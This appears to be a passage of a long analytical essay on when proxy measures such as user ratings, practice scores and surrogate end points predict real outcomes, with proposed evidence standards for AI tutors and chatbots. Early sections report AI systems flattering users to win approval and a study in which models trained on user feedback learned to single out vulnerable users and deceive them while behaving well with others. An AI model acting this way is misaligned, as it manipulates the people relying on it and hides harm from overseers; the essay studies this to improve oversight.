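Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 leading models on 2,000 online forum posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time. Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026) quotes a letter to the journal *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objects that strangers online are a poor standard, since people flatter each other in ordinary life. Cheng and colleagues replied that they had chosen judges with no stake in the dispute, and that a comparison with paid online workers gave similar results. Meng's objection affects estimates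 of how much more agreeable chatbots are than a friend would be, but not the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply.

Asking users whether a chatbot was fair would not have exposed the problem either. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the flattering and critical versions as equally objective.

Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgements that aren't really theirs, or to actions against their own values. Such conversations are rare. In 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, the most common severe form, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate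 or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average.

The pattern changed when people appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. Some sent an ex-partner or a relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Anthropic reports that ratings were below average when people had acted on what Claude said or adopted its moral judgements. However, people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations favourably.

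These are correlations, and only some users give ratings. People may also be more likely to return to a conversation to report an action that went badly, which would lower the ratings of advice they had followed. Both findings still count against approval as a proxy, because ratings were highest where the team saw more risk and, for false beliefs, stayed high afterwards.

An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these vulnerable users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to tell apart than real ones. If a chatbot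 lowered the well-being of 2% of its users by one standard deviation (SD), the average would fall by only 0.02 SD, and an experiment would need about 2 × 7.84 / 0.02² ≈ 39,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the drop.

### Ratings after the consequences

If people regret some advice only after following it, a natural remedy is to ask for the rating later. Real consequences can take months, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating them. Suppose a customer asks whether a bicycle rack will fit a particular car, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. The customer would probably rate that answer highly at the time. With this method, the rater first sees a simulated outcome, in which the rack arrives and doesn't fit, and then rates the advice. The chatbot learns from this later rating. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, the method left users better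 off than training on immediate ratings did, and they remained highly satisfied.

A simulation is only as good as its predictions. It is easy to check whether a rack fits a car, but harder to predict how an angry friend will respond to a message sent on the AI's advice, or what a tutor's pupil will remember next year. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. If the language model that writes the simulated outcomes tends to flatter, it may predict that the friend will come round, and the rater will still reward the flattering advice.

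Companies could instead wait and ask real users a month later. If enough people replied, this would reveal some of the messages they regretted. It would not reveal false beliefs that they still held, or harm that they didn't connect with the chatbot. Many of the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study were likewise grateful for counselling that had not helped them. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same weakness, because people can be satisfied for years with advice that did them no good. When a user has asked for advice about a quarrel, a company would learn more by asking whether the two people are speaking again than by asking whether the advice was helpful.

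## Why some proxies held and others failed

The examples come from medicine, early childhood, job training, online platforms, AI tutors, support chatbots, the mMitra calls and the GPT-4o update. Some proxies held, some gains shrank, disappeared or reversed, and some real benefits did not show up in the proxy.

| Case | Proxy | Outcome | Delay | What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
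| CAST | Fewer extra heartbeats | Survival | 10 months | Reversed | Drugs' other effects on the heart |
| Blood pressure drugs | Systolic pressure | Strokes | Years | Held | High pressure itself causes strokes |
| Project STAR | Kindergarten test | Earnings at 25 to 27 | 20 years | Held | Perhaps lasting habits such as effort |
| Tennessee pre-kindergarten | Early literacy | Sixth-grade achievement | 7 years | Reversed | Unknown |
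| Baby's First Years | Brain activity at one | Skills at four | 3 years | Vanished | Chance, fade-out or no causal link |
| Riverside job programme | Index from six quarters | Employment over nine years | 7½ years | Held | Programme worked through early jobs |
| Job Corps | Index from years two and three | Earnings in year four | 1 year | Missed half the benefit | Training delayed earnings |
| Netflix | Target metric over 14 days | Same metric over 63 days | 7 weeks | Mostly held | Early reading of the target |
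| Facebook filters | Items viewed | Overall activity | 2 years | Reversed | Readers tired of clickbait |
| GPT Base in Turkey | Practice score | Exam without help | Under 90 minutes | Reversed | Chatbot gave the answers |
| Warm chatbots | First-session ratings | Emotional and social health | 4 weeks | Lead shrank, no health benefit | Novelty wore off |
| Therabot | Depression score at week 4 | Same score at week 8 | 4 weeks | Held | Early reading of the outcome |
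| mMitra calls | Listening time | Mothers' and babies' health | Months | Unclear | The call may matter more than the listening |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs ratings | Benefit to users | Unknown | Outcome not measured | Training rewarded flattery |

Whether a proxy held depended little on the length of the delay and more on how the intervention changed the proxy. Practice scores with GPT Base failed to predict results on an exam in the same session, while kindergarten scores predicted earnings twenty years later fairly well.

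### Three causal routes

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), by the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, describes several ways a proxy can fail. The proxy may be a by-product of the disease that doesn't affect how patients fare. The disease may harm patients in several ways, and the proxy may reflect only one of them. Or the treatment may have unexpected effects unrelated to the disease, which Fleming and DeMets thought even more likely.

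*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recounts three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed in 2013 for judging the risk of a surrogate paradox. Might something else cause both the proxy and the outcome? Might the treatment harm the outcome by a path that bypasses the proxy? Might the treatment change the proxy in different people from those whose outcome depends on the proxy? An evaluator who can answer "probably not" to all three can trust the proxy more, but the answers require judgement.

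If a proxy and an outcome are linked only by a common cause, improving the proxy usually leaves the outcome unchanged rather than making it worse. For example, if skill produces both good practice scores and good exam marks, a tool that raises scores without changing skill won't change exam marks. Marks would fall only if something else lowered them, or if raising practice scores was itself harmful and the effect of skill on both measures hid that harm. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) cites the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as a treatment that looked effective on a surrogate but had no effect on the main outcome.

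Adjusting for people's characteristics often fails to remove a common cause. The music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment that varied how many adverts listeners heard. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, forecasts from non-experimental data were often biased even with detailed controls, and some had the wrong sign.

The invented tutor in the first section was an example of the bypass. The third route is harder to notice because it can occur even when the proxy does cause the outcome and the treatment has no other effects. Suppose a support chatbot has 70 sociable users and 30 isolated ones, and its developer judges a new version by how much time users spend with other people. The new version encourages the sociable users to go out more, but the isolated users stay in and talk to the chatbot.

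| | 70 sociable users | 30 isolated users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in weekly hours with people | +2 | −1 | +1.1 |
| Well-being points gained per extra hour | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Change in well-being (points) | 0 | −3 | −0.9 |

The developer sees that time with people has risen by 1.1 hours. An experiment that gave everyone an extra hour of company would confirm that an hour is worth 0.9 points on average. Multiplying the two gives a forecast gain of about 1 point, but average well-being actually falls by 0.9. The forecast leaves out a term:

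average effect = (average change in proxy × average value of one unit) + covariance

The covariance is negative when the proxy rises most in the people whose long-term outcomes benefit least from that rise. Here the covariance is −1.89, so the average effect on the long-term outcome is 1.1 × 0.9 − 1.89 = −0.9.

The same mismatch can hide a benefit. If isolated users gained two hours and sociable users lost one, average time with people would fall by 0.1 hours while average well-being rose by 1.8 points. A developer can catch either error by reporting results for the two groups separately, but must first work out which groups matter.

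### Which route each case took

CAST is usually explained as a bypass, in which the drugs suppressed extra beats but separately made the heart more vulnerable. A common cause probably contributed too, since a badly damaged heart produces both extra beats and sudden death.

In the Turkish trial, practice scores failed as a proxy for the same two reasons, and the comparison with GPT Tutor strengthens the evidence for both. GPT Base's answers broke the usual link between practice scores and skill, and also spared pupils the effort of learning.

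Job Corps training raised later pay in a way that early earnings did not reflect. The treatment in the interferon gamma trial also had a benefit that the proxy did not reflect.

People who followed a chatbot's advice felt better weeks later, but so did people who had only chatted about hobbies. The most likely explanation is that a common cause led people both to follow the advice and to feel better. Warm chatbots are harder to classify. Nobody has shown that people who enjoy a first conversation more tend to have better health later, so there may have been no association between enjoyment and health to mislead anyone.

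Attachment to the chatbot could still do harm that ratings don't record. Kirk and colleagues compared people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to people who debated policy with a cold one. They estimated that, in the first group, one additional person in every 11 came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Less time with other people is another plausible source of harm that ratings miss. *Living with AI Companions* linked it to continued use of chatbots as companions, but this evidence is correlational.

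Verma and colleagues call improved listening in mMitra "a strong proxy", but if the calls did increase calcium use, the conversation with the health worker may have done so directly rather than through improved listening. The programme is also the most likely example of the third route, because the mothers whose listening is easiest to raise may not be those whose health depends on it. Dasgupta and colleagues report that mothers were eligible for a call only if they had answered a recorded message in the previous four weeks, which excluded those who had stopped answering altogether. Without health data, nobody can tell whether excluding them matters.

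The reasons for the remaining failures are less certain. The Facebook result would be a bypass if disappointment with clickbait built up without showing in the number of items viewed. The cause of the Tennessee result is unknown, so it can't be assigned to a route. In the GPT-4o update, flattery probably raised approval without making replies more useful. Experiments on flattering advice suggest it also did some direct harm, but this is an inference from other studies.

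A proxy can also be misleading because the short-term effect was due to chance or later faded. Either could explain the result in Baby's First Years, and fading explains the result in the Pakistani therapy trial.

None of these cases clearly took the third route. That is weak evidence that the route is rare, because researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the treatment. They can compare groups, such as sociable and isolated users, but most of these studies reported mainly averages.

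### What the reliable proxies had in common

Netflix's two-week figures and Therabot's four-week depression scores were early measurements of the outcome itself, so they could mislead only about what happened later. But DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that outcomes that matter to people often reflect many factors, which reduces the effect a trial can expect to find. A narrower measure may show a clearer effect because it leaves out most of those factors.

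Blood pressure and kindergarten test scores held as proxies for strokes and earnings, even though neither is an early measurement of the outcome itself. Facebook's and YouTube's early usage figures were early measurements of the outcome, but they failed as proxies. An early measurement can also get the direction of an effect right and its size badly wrong. In an experiment on adverts at Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

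Proxies also did better when the new intervention resembled ones that researchers had already followed up. Regulators trusted blood pressure one drug class at a time, and Netflix's 200 tests were all of recommendation algorithms. But *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* describes a first study that measures both the proxy and the outcome, and a second that measures only the proxy. Even if the proxy and the outcome agreed in the first study, the treatment could still be harmful in the second.

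A proxy can fail even when the samples are similar. In Job Corps, the two halves of the sample were alike by design, but the early measures did not capture how the training worked.

In education, pupils' scores on practice with help were misleading, and tests without help were a better guide. Similarly, in the childhood programmes with adult follow-up, effects measured a year or two after a programme ended predicted adult outcomes better than effects measured at the end.

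Withdrawing the intervention before measuring makes sense only if people will eventually have to do without it. A patient who will take a blood pressure drug for life doesn't need to stop taking it before a reading. Removing help is not always enough, since rereading looked like the best study method on an unaided test given five minutes later. Later tests tend to be better proxies, though Project STAR is an exception.

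Finally, the proxies that held had not been heavily optimised. The heart emoji was a reasonable sign of a good reply until Meta trained chatbots to earn it. People can also optimise a proxy without an algorithm. In Turkey, pupils had a reason to raise their practice scores because the scores counted towards their grades.

The algorithm in the Taiwanese Python course is an exception because it relied on fast signals and still improved unaided exam scores. It chose among programming problems, so it had fewer ways to raise the signals without teaching anything than a chatbot that can write any reply. A proxy can also fail without an extensive search for ways to raise it, as early literacy did in Tennessee.

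These four features come from looking back at a small number of cases, so some may fit by chance. They can also occur together. Netflix used an early measurement of its target, tested similar changes and could safely measure results while the new ranking was still in place, so its success does not show which feature mattered most.

### Famous failures and unseen ones

Famous cases like these could make proxies look worse than they are. Most experts at the platform workshop made this objection, and Google has found that short-run effects usually have the same sign as long-run ones. Regulators approved the leukaemia drug imatinib early because of its effect on a surrogate, and long-term studies then found that it improved survival (*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, 2026).

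This objection is right about reversals: the usual failure in the cardiovascular review was a gain that never reached the outcome.

However, researchers have never checked most proxies against the outcome. Later trials checked only 44 of that review's 157 positive surrogate results, and confirmed 24. If trials checked the other 113 too, the overall confirmation rate would be 15% (24/157) if all of them failed and 87% (137/157) if all succeeded. The true rate is probably well inside that range, but we can't narrow it much from the published record.

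The two objections are stronger in some fields than in others. At least seven platforms run some experiments on single features for three months or more, so their experts have some evidence for their view that reversals are rare, even though companies usually stop bad tests early. Few studies of AI tools in education have included a delayed test, so the lack of reported reversals after a year is no reason to think they are rare.

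Benefits that a surrogate misses are even harder to find. Companies have little reason to pay for an outcome trial after a surrogate trial fails, so nobody knows how many useful treatments they have dropped.

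## What to require before an AI acts on a proxy

Drug regulators often let doctors use a treatment, under conditions, before anyone knows its effect on the outcome that matters. The FDA grades proxies, which it calls surrogates, as candidate, reasonably likely or validated. Researchers are still evaluating a candidate surrogate. AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* explains that a "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong case from biology or population studies but too little trial data to count as validated. Such a surrogate can support only accelerated approval, the provisional route that many cancer drugs have taken. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval.

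A surrogate's good grade doesn't remove the need to check the treatment for harm. In *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints*, Fleming and Powers limit both upper grades of surrogate to a specific class of interventions and require evidence that the treatment's unintended effects pose an acceptable risk.

More than a year after accelerated approval, some companies had not finalised a protocol for the required confirmatory trial or enrolled any patients. Congress responded in 2022, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is*. The FDA can now require the trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or by a set date afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) says the agency can also set enrolment targets, the protocol and a completion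 date. If the trial shows no benefit, or the company neglects it, the FDA can withdraw the drug. Clinical Leader (2026) reports that the agency's draft guidance on the new rules was still not final in May 2026.

An AI company could follow the same sequence. It might release a tutor because pupils did better on an unaided test after a week, provided that pupils were already enrolled in a trial that included an exam a year later. The order matters because a company has less reason to finish the trial quickly once its tutor is on sale, and few pupils who already use the tutor will agree to stop.

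### How close a correlation has to be

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses whether treatments benefit patients. It is the only agency of its kind that sets a minimum correlation for a surrogate, according to a 2026 task-force report by Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) gives thresholds for the trial-level correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome. Given reliable studies, the surrogate is valid if the correlation and the lower end of its confidence interval are both at least 0.85. The surrogate is invalid if the correlation is 0.7 or below, and its validity is unclear in between.

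Few proxies would pass. Even disease-free survival in the trials of HER2 breast cancer drugs falls just short. It explained 85% of the variation, with a lower limit of 67%, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.92 with a lower limit of 0.82.

When a proxy's validity is unclear, IQWiG can still draw a conclusion if the effect on the proxy is large enough. It compares that effect with the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest gain in the proxy that predicts a real benefit. In an invented example, reading programmes' later gains average half their early gains, and 95% of programmes fall within 0.1 SD of that prediction. An early gain of 0.1 SD then predicts a later effect between −0.05 and +0.15 SD, so the programme could do harm. At 0.2 SD the range starts at zero, so 0.2 SD is the threshold.

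A new programme raises early scores by 0.3 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.44. Part of that interval is below the threshold of 0.2, so IQWiG would not call the later benefit proven. The 80% interval, from 0.21 to 0.39, is entirely above the threshold, so under the 2011 proposal the result would count at most as an "indication", the middle of three grades of certainty.

Small sets of trials rarely meet these standards. In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, Buch and Schönstein (2025) simulated five trials of 1,000 patients each, with a treatment that cut the rates of disease progression and death by 30%. Although the two effects were closely correlated, the threshold method produced proof only about 40% of the time. Both researchers work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which might gain from looser rules.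 Their result is still a warning for education, where nobody has even five long trials of similar AI tutors. Guidance for NICE, England's counterpart to IQWiG, suggests that a minimum correlation may be unnecessary and focuses on how uncertain the predictions are.

IQWiG's current *General Methods Version 8.0* (2025) also calls for researchers to validate a surrogate within comparable interventions, such as drugs that work in a similar way. Without adequate validation, an effect on the surrogate does not count as proof of benefit, however large it is.

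### Ship, test or kill

Every week, companies that build on language models score changes with an automated test, then decide whether to release them or run an experiment with users first. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) turns the threshold idea into a rule for this decision. A company releases a change if its proxy gain is large enough, drops it if the proxy falls far enough, and runs a randomised experiment on everything in between.

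The running example is a customer support chatbot. The proxy is the share of replies that an automated judge rates as correct, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem stays solved for seven days without help from a human. To set the limits, the company needs records of past changes for which it measured both effects. If the effects follow a bell curve, the smallest gain that justifies shipping is

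required gain = m + (z × √v − k) × A / C

m is the average effect of past changes on the proxy, and k is their average effect on the outcome. A is the variance of the measured proxy effects, C is the covariance between true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, and v is the variance in outcome effects that the proxy leaves unexplained. z depends on how much risk the company accepts, and is 1.645 if it accepts a 5% chance that the change does nothing or does harm.

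In the example, m is 0.5 percentage points, k is 0.05, A is 5, C is 0.465 and v is 0.047. The true effects on the proxy explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on the outcome (R² = 0.6). Then

required gain = 0.5 + (1.645 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5 / 0.465 ≈ 3.8 points

The matching limit for rejecting a change is a fall of about 3.9 points. Without an experiment, the company would ship 7% of its changes and reject 2.5%. It would test the other 90%, so even a fairly good proxy replaces only about one experiment in ten.

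The company's own records would make the proxy look much worse than this. Each past experiment measured its effects with some error, which increases the variance of the results but not the covariance between proxy and outcome effects. True effects account for 80% of the variance in measured proxy effects but only 50% of the variance in measured outcome effects. The true R² of 0.6 therefore appears in the raw records as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the true R² were 0.24 and the other inputs stayed the same, the formula would require a gain of about 7.2 points, which only about one change in 700 achieves. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known error variance before calculating R².

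Errors can also make a proxy look better than it is, as they did at Zalando when the same customers supplied the data for both the proxy and the outcome. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the two measurements raised the estimated R² from 0.6 to 0.98. A company therefore has to measure the proxy and the outcome on different people or tasks before it makes the correction.

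### Why individual-level validity is not enough

Schultzberg also proves that a proxy can meet Prentice's condition perfectly in every trial and still give no information about which interventions help. The table shows an example adapted from the proof, using four invented hint designs with effects in arbitrary units.

| Hint design | Rise in practice score | Effect of each unit on later skill | Total effect on later skill |
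|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| F | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| G | 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| H | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Under each design, the whole effect passes through the practice score. Two pupils in the same trial with equal scores have equal prospects, whichever hints they got, so the proxy passes Prentice's test under all four designs. But the long-term effect of a one-unit rise in the score differs between designs. Rises of 1 and 2 each lead to a gain as often as to a loss, so a company that knew only the rise could predict which would follow no better than chance.

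A proxy can also rank designs correctly and yet fail Prentice's test. Suppose a short quiz measures skill with a lot of random error, and every design raises average quiz scores by exactly as much as it raises average later skill. Average quiz scores would then rank the designs perfectly, but the quiz would fail Prentice's test because a pupil's single noisy score doesn't capture everything the design did for that pupil.

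An automated judge that agrees well with human graders can also mislead if it is slightly less accurate on the new version than on the old. In Schultzberg's example, a change raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge correctly marks 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar. Its scores therefore show a fall of 0.25 points, and scoring more replies would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

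Schultzberg tried the rule on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After correction for noise, effects on the rating explained about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks. At a 10% risk, the required gain was 134 points on a 100-point scale, which no change could reach, so the rule sent all 183 to an experiment. That is the safe response to a poor proxy, but the test was easy because there was little reason to expect clarity to predict clicks. The test doesn't show that the rule picks good changes when the proxy is better.

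The rule also requires records of more past changes than most developers have. With 100 records, the estimated rule exceeded its 5% target error rate in 20% of simulations, and with 400 it did so in 6%. A popular tutoring app may have tested 400 wordings of hints, but no parenting programme has had 400 trials. The company also has to define the class of changes before looking at the results. In one simulation, Schultzberg pooled a class with an R² of 0.72 and another with an R² of 0.02. When applied to the second class, the pooled rule had more than twice the target error rate.

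The formula has two limits that matter more for tutors and therapy than for customer support. It caps the chance of harm but doesn't account for how severe the harm is, so it treats a 5% chance of slightly slower learning the same as a 5% chance of more suicides. It also can only predict the outcome in the company's records, so if those records stop after seven days, the forecast does too.

### Why validation expires

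Once a company acts on such a rule, it stops collecting the evidence that justified the rule. At a 10% risk, the support company would run experiments only on changes with proxy effects between about −3.0 and +2.9 points, and would ship anything better without measuring the outcome. If its engineers found ways to raise the judge's score without helping customers, most of the damage would come from changes that nobody tests. Schultzberg proves that the remaining experiments are compatible with any failure rate, from 0% to 100%, among the changes shipped without a test.

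In one of the paper's simulations, proxy gains above 2 points start to make the outcome worse partway through the run. The company still ships about 19 of every 150 changes, and 31% of those shipped do nothing or do harm, three times the promised maximum. Statistical monitoring of the ordinary experiments detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

A company can recover the missing evidence with audit experiments, in which it picks a random share of the changes it would have shipped on the proxy alone and measures their outcomes. When the simulated company audited 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds of changes after the problem began. Bad changes shipped after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run. The company would take longer to detect the same problem if it audited a smaller share. An audit doesn't have to delay a release, because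 the company can give most users the change immediately and keep a random few on the old version.

A bandit algorithm has the same problem. As it selects one hint more often, it collects less evidence about the others, and the only outcome it measures is its reward. To audit it, a company could choose the hint at random for one pupil in twenty and compare unaided scores a week later.

Audits test changes one at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up across several. Each change in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, had looked beneficial on its own. A holdout that keeps a random group on last year's version measures the combined effect of all the changes, though it can't show which change was responsible. The experts in *Evaluating for the long term* warned that a surrogate learned from old experiments goes out of date as companies start to test different things. They considered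 at least some long experiments essential for validating a surrogate index, and thought even a few would be very informative.

### A graded requirement

An AI tutor couldn't improve if every new hint needed a long trial, but a week of ratings is far too little evidence for a therapy chatbot. The scale below combines the standards above with the cases in earlier sections. It is untested, and no agency has adopted it.

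| Level | Starting point | Evidence before general use | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any harm would be minor and easy to undo | An early reading of the outcome, or a proxy linked to it across individuals with a plausible mechanism | Random audits and separate measures of harm |
| 2 | Harm could be serious, or hard to undo | Trial-level evidence from the same class of interventions, with a proxy gain above the threshold effect | The same, plus a trial of the outcome that is already enrolling |
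| 3 | Harm could be serious and hard to undo | A randomised trial that measures the outcome, or the latest stage of it that anyone can reasonably wait for | The same, plus a long holdout and follow-up through records |

The requirement rises by one level if the intervention is novel and by one level if the optimisation is strong, up to level 3. An intervention is novel if no comparable one has long-term results. Optimisation is strong if the system searches a wide range of possible actions for whatever raises the proxy, or trains on the proxy directly. For example, a language model that learns to write any reply that earns approval searches a great deal, while a bandit that picks among four approved hints searches very little.

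Potential harm comes first because an error rate that is tolerable for a film recommendation can be unacceptable for a heart drug. Reversibility matters because checks made after the AI acts can only limit damage that someone can still stop.

On this scale, CAST's drugs would have needed a level 3 trial, and most of Netflix's ranking changes would have gone ahead at level 1. Facebook's removal of quality filters would probably have gone ahead at level 1 too, and only the holdout would have revealed the mistake, two years later. The scale depends on somebody foreseeing the possible harm. Debriefing after a trauma looked harmless in the 1980s, and a committee might well have put it at level 1, so even the lowest level includes audits and separate measures of harm.

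### Subgroups and separate measures of harm

A proxy can be right on average and wrong for some groups. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) tested early measures in 80 simulated experiments built from two public datasets. The best measures moved in the same overall direction as the long-term outcome at least 97% of the time. But within particular groups of users, the early measure moved in the opposite direction from the overall outcome in 13% of checks for advertising and 68% for video recommendations. Some of these mismatches may be accurate warnings, because Amudala compared each group's early result with the long-term outcome for everyone. If frequent viewers lose while others gain, a proxy that correctly shows their loss counts as a mismatch. To find out whether the proxy is wrong for a group, a company has to measure the long-term outcome within that group.

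Measuring an effect within one group takes far more people than measuring the overall average. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD needs about 1,570 people in each arm. If the group of interest makes up a tenth of users, an ordinary experiment needs about 15,700 in each arm to include enough of them. A company can avoid most of that increase by recruiting extra people from the groups it worries about, such as isolated users of a support chatbot or pupils who are already behind. It should name those groups in advance, because a search through dozens of groups is likely to turn up one that appears harmed just by chance.

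IQWiG treats harm as an "essential and equal component" of its assessments and looks for it separately from benefit. Asking people about a list of known side effects uncovers more of them than asking generally how they are feeling, but only the general question will pick up effects that nobody expected. The list might include giving up sooner when help is unavailable, for a tutor, or seeing friends less often, for a chatbot. These measures should stay out of the reward. A designer who foresees a harm can add a penalty for it, as Oralytics does for too many messages, but a measure that the algorithm is optimizing is no longer an independent check.

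Detecting rare harms takes even more people. If none of 106 users has a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 106, or one in 35. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, about 3,000 users would have to be followed without any of them having a crisis. Even then, the company would need a comparison group to know whether the chatbot raised the rate.

### When to stop, and who decides

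A company should write its stopping rules before it sees any results. The rules should require it to withdraw a change if a measure of harm crosses a set limit, and to suspend decisions based on the proxy if audited changes do worse than the proxy predicted. In Schultzberg's example, shipped changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, so a series of audits well below that figure means the proxy no longer works. If a company checks ordinary p-values every week, chance alone will eventually trigger an alarm, so it needs a test designed for repeated checking. The one in Schultzberg's simulation gave a false alarm in 2.5% of runs.

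Permission to act on a proxy should also have an end date. One model is the FDA's new power to set completion dates. If the company doesn't have the outcome data by the end date, it should go back to testing every change. Good early results are a weaker reason to stop a trial than bad ones, because once everyone in the control group has the new version, the trial can no longer show whether the gain lasts.

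Choosing the acceptable risk is a value judgement. In the support example, raising it from 5% to 10% lowers the required gain from 3.8 points to 2.9 and nearly doubles the share of changes that ship without an experiment. A team whose bonuses depend on the proxy has an incentive to choose the higher risk and to define the class of interventions broadly.

IQWiG's arrangements offer a model. Its scientists may not take outside work that could call their independence into question, and it publishes its findings regardless of what the commissioning body would prefer. It keeps any advice its staff give on a study's design separate from the later assessment. It also asks affected people which outcomes matter to them. For level 3 decisions about an AI system, a board from outside the company could hold the outcome data and have the power to stop a release, as CAST's safety board could stop its trial.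 Pupils, parents and patients could help decide what counts as harm. Level 1 decisions are too numerous for a board to review each one, but it could approve the rule and inspect the audits.

### A hint policy, a therapy chatbot and a parenting programme

A bandit algorithm that chooses between two wordings of the same hint belongs at level 1. It can use success on the second attempt as its reward, since the wordings differ little and the company can restore the old one overnight. A popular tutor has enough pupils to run the unaided audit described above every week.

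Adding full solutions to the choices moves the policy up a level, because success with a solution on the screen differs from success after a hint. If the company instead trains a language model to write whatever help raises practice scores, the system moves to level 3 because it is both novel and strongly optimised. The trial in Turkey is a reason to take that classification seriously. The evidence should then come from an unaided exam at least several weeks after the lessons, and another after a year for pupils who use the tutor throughout.

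A therapy chatbot starts at level 2 or above because it could seriously harm someone in crisis, and its novelty raises it to level 3. An eight-week trial is a good start because reducing symptoms is itself a benefit. If people will use the chatbot for months, the trial should also measure symptoms, contact with other people and reliance on the chatbot at six and twelve months. To detect a difference of 0.2 SD in symptoms, about 390 people in each group need to finish the trial, which means enrolling about 560 per group if 30% drop out. The comparison group could get an established treatment or an older version of the chatbot, so that nobody spends a year on a waiting list.

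After such a trial, the developer could use four-week symptom scores to choose between similar versions, with audits at six months. Mood straight after a session should not be used as a reward, because that would favour reassurance over exposure exercises, and no trial has shown that this mood predicts recovery.

Parenting programmes are the hardest of the three, because the outcome takes decades and the child's early years happen only once. Suppose an AI system decides which parents get a call and writes the advice they hear. Time spent listening is too indirect a measure of the child's development to justify either decision, and the system is new, so the system belongs at level 3. The first decision can't wait 20 years for a result. A reasonable time to make it is one to two years after the programme ends, because in the childhood programmes with adult follow-up, effects measured then predicted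 adult effects far better than immediate effects did. Researchers could ask parents at the outset for permission to link school and health records later.

The average effect in those programmes was 0.06 SD after one to two years, and a trial needs about 4,400 children in each group to detect an effect that small. A service as large as mMitra could run a trial that big, but a small charity could not. The charity would do better to deliver a programme that others have already followed up, and to let the AI decide only things like what time of day to call.

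### Delay, new versions and fairness

The strongest objection to these requirements is that people need help now. A depressed person with no therapist gains nothing from a careful trial that reports in two years. Delay does harm people, and level 3 of the scale involves accepting that harm. But a large service can help most people while it runs the test. If a company gives a new tutor to nearly all of its million pupils and later tests 10,000 of them, it needs only about 850 pupils without the tutor to detect a difference of 0.1 SD, so fewer than one in 1,000 has to wait. In a small service, testing does conflict with helping people now. The best argument for acting early there is a proxy that is itself part of the outcome, such as relief from symptoms, combined with close supervision.

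Developers also object that the company will have replaced the model several times before a trial of a year or more produces results. The workshop's experts listed this among their unsolved problems, because products often change during a long experiment, and an algorithm can change just by learning from new data. One answer is to test the service as pupils receive it, updates included, against ordinary lessons. The result then describes the company's way of building tutors, which lasts longer than any one model. Another is to test design choices that carry over to later models, such as whether the tutor gives answers before the pupil has tried.

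A new model may respond to the same instructions so differently that it belongs to a new class, and evidence from the old model then counts for less. Before each major replacement, the company could compare how users of the new and old models do on an unaided test after a few weeks. That would reveal a large early loss, but not whether the year-long result still holds.

Finally, assigning a promising treatment by lottery wrongs nobody who has agreed to take part, as long as experts don't know which option is better. Some people think it unfair to withhold the treatment this way. Many doctors had the same objection to giving a placebo to patients with extra heartbeats, but in CAST the patients on placebo fared better. A lottery is also a fair way to share something scarce. Tennessee had too few preschool places, and ARMMAN has too few health workers to phone every mother.

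The objection is right where good evidence already shows that a treatment works, and a trial should then give the comparison group that treatment. The objection is also right about consent. Companies run most product experiments without asking the people in them, which may be acceptable when testing the wording of a hint. For a therapy chatbot or a year of a child's schooling, the patient or parent should know that chance will decide which version the patient or child gets, and what will happen if the other version proves better.
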